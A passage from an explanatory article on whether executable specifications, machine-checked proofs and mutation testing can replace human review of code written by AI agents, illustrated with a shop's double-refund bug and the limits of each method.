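An AI reviewer that sees only the code has to guess what the code should do. A specification states what it should do, and an executable specification can also test the code automatically. For the refund feature, one line might read, "If the shop has already refunded an order and receives the same request again, it pays nothing." The computer sets up that situation, sends the second request and checks whether any money moves. This test would catch the missing check every time, regardless of what the agent or the AI reviewer knows about payments.

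Executable specifications caught every bug in Zietsman's experiments, but this was certain to happen because they targeted the planted bugs. In real projects, somebody has to think of the repeated request before it causes trouble, so specifications are best at enforcing what someone already knows. They can stop the double refund from returning if an agent later tidies up the code and removes a check that looks unnecessary.

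A machine-checked proof can cover every case, while tests try only particular ones. An engineer might state that the total refunded for an order never exceeds what the customer paid. An agent would write the feature along with a mathematical proof of that statement, and a small program would verify each step. Nobody would need to trust the agent or read its code to be sure of that one property. Where a company can get such a proof, it is better than any human review of the same property.

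The proof holds only under its assumptions. If the engineers assumed that every request arrives only once, a repeated request could still make the shop pay twice, even if the proof is flawless. The proof also doesn't cover anything they left out, such as whether the feature reveals one customer's address to another.

Zietsman lists other problems that specifications handle badly. Some faults appear only in a running system, such as when two requests arrive at the same moment or part of the network fails, and monitoring may be the best way to find them. Code can also meet every requirement while slowly becoming a mess. Zietsman also writes, "If the specification is wrong, the pipeline confirms the wrong thing." For example, a proof can't decide whether a customer who paid half with a gift card, or canceled after the parcel left the warehouse, should get a cash refund.

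Agents can draft specifications too. Zietsman cites a study at BMW in which an AI tool wrote test scenarios in under five minutes, and practitioners reported that it often saved a full day of work per feature. A person still has to review the scenarios to check that they are right. They are shorter and easier to read than code, but a reviewer who has approved 200 good scenarios in a row may not read the next one closely.

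### Why compilers are a poor comparison

People who expect code reading to disappear often point to compilers, the programs that turn a programmer's code into instructions for the processor. Almost nobody reads those instructions now. Perhaps agents will make today's code just as uninteresting.

But compilers work from a language definition that specifies what a valid program must do, so engineers can run the same program through two compilers and investigate any difference in the results. Many people also use the same compiler, so when one of them runs into a bug, the fix helps everyone. An instruction like "Let customers cancel an order and get their money back" has no such definition. Two good agents could both follow it and still handle a repeated request differently, and if one gets it wrong, this shop's customers will be the first to encounter the mistake.

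The comparison works better when something else determines the right answer, as the old program did for Bun. It also works for a feature with a thorough specification, since an agent's code can vary each time as long as it always meets the specification.

Programmers who trust a compiler still read the source code they give it. The equivalent with agents would be to read the specification with the same care. A specification detailed enough to settle every case would start to look like a program, and reading it would be very close to code review.

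### Does judging a specification take coding skill?

Some of the checking doesn't require experience writing code. A shop manager can say whether a customer should ever get two refunds. A medical billing clerk would probably be more likely than most engineers to know the diagnosis rule that all four AI reviewers missed. Companies that write specifications in plain language could get more help from such people than they did through code review.

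Noticing what a specification leaves out is harder. A manager who reads "the customer gets the money back" has no reason to ask about repeated requests unless they know that payment software resends them. Engineers tend to learn this when one of their own programs fails. Someone who has stopped coding may still remember to ask about it for years, because asking doesn't require remembering how to write a command. But the pilots who lost track of what had to happen next give some reason to doubt this.

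Test results also need interpretation. A test can run a line of code without checking whether it did the right thing, so a test suite can run nearly all the code and pass while missing faults. Mutation testing, in which a tool deliberately adds faults to see whether the tests catch them, gives better evidence. If the tool deletes the check for an earlier refund and every test still passes, the tests don't protect against refunding a customer twice. Anyone can read the resulting score, but someone has to understand the missed faults to judge whether they matter. Proofs may demand even more expertise, because their statements are often in a formal notation that many programmers can't read. A company that replaced code review with proofs might need fewer but more specialized reviewers.

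The success of teams that have stopped reading code is still weak evidence of how well people who have never written any would do the same job. At OpenAI, engineers still write the acceptance criteria and decide what an agent is missing when it gets stuck. They presumably learned to make those judgments partly by writing software themselves.
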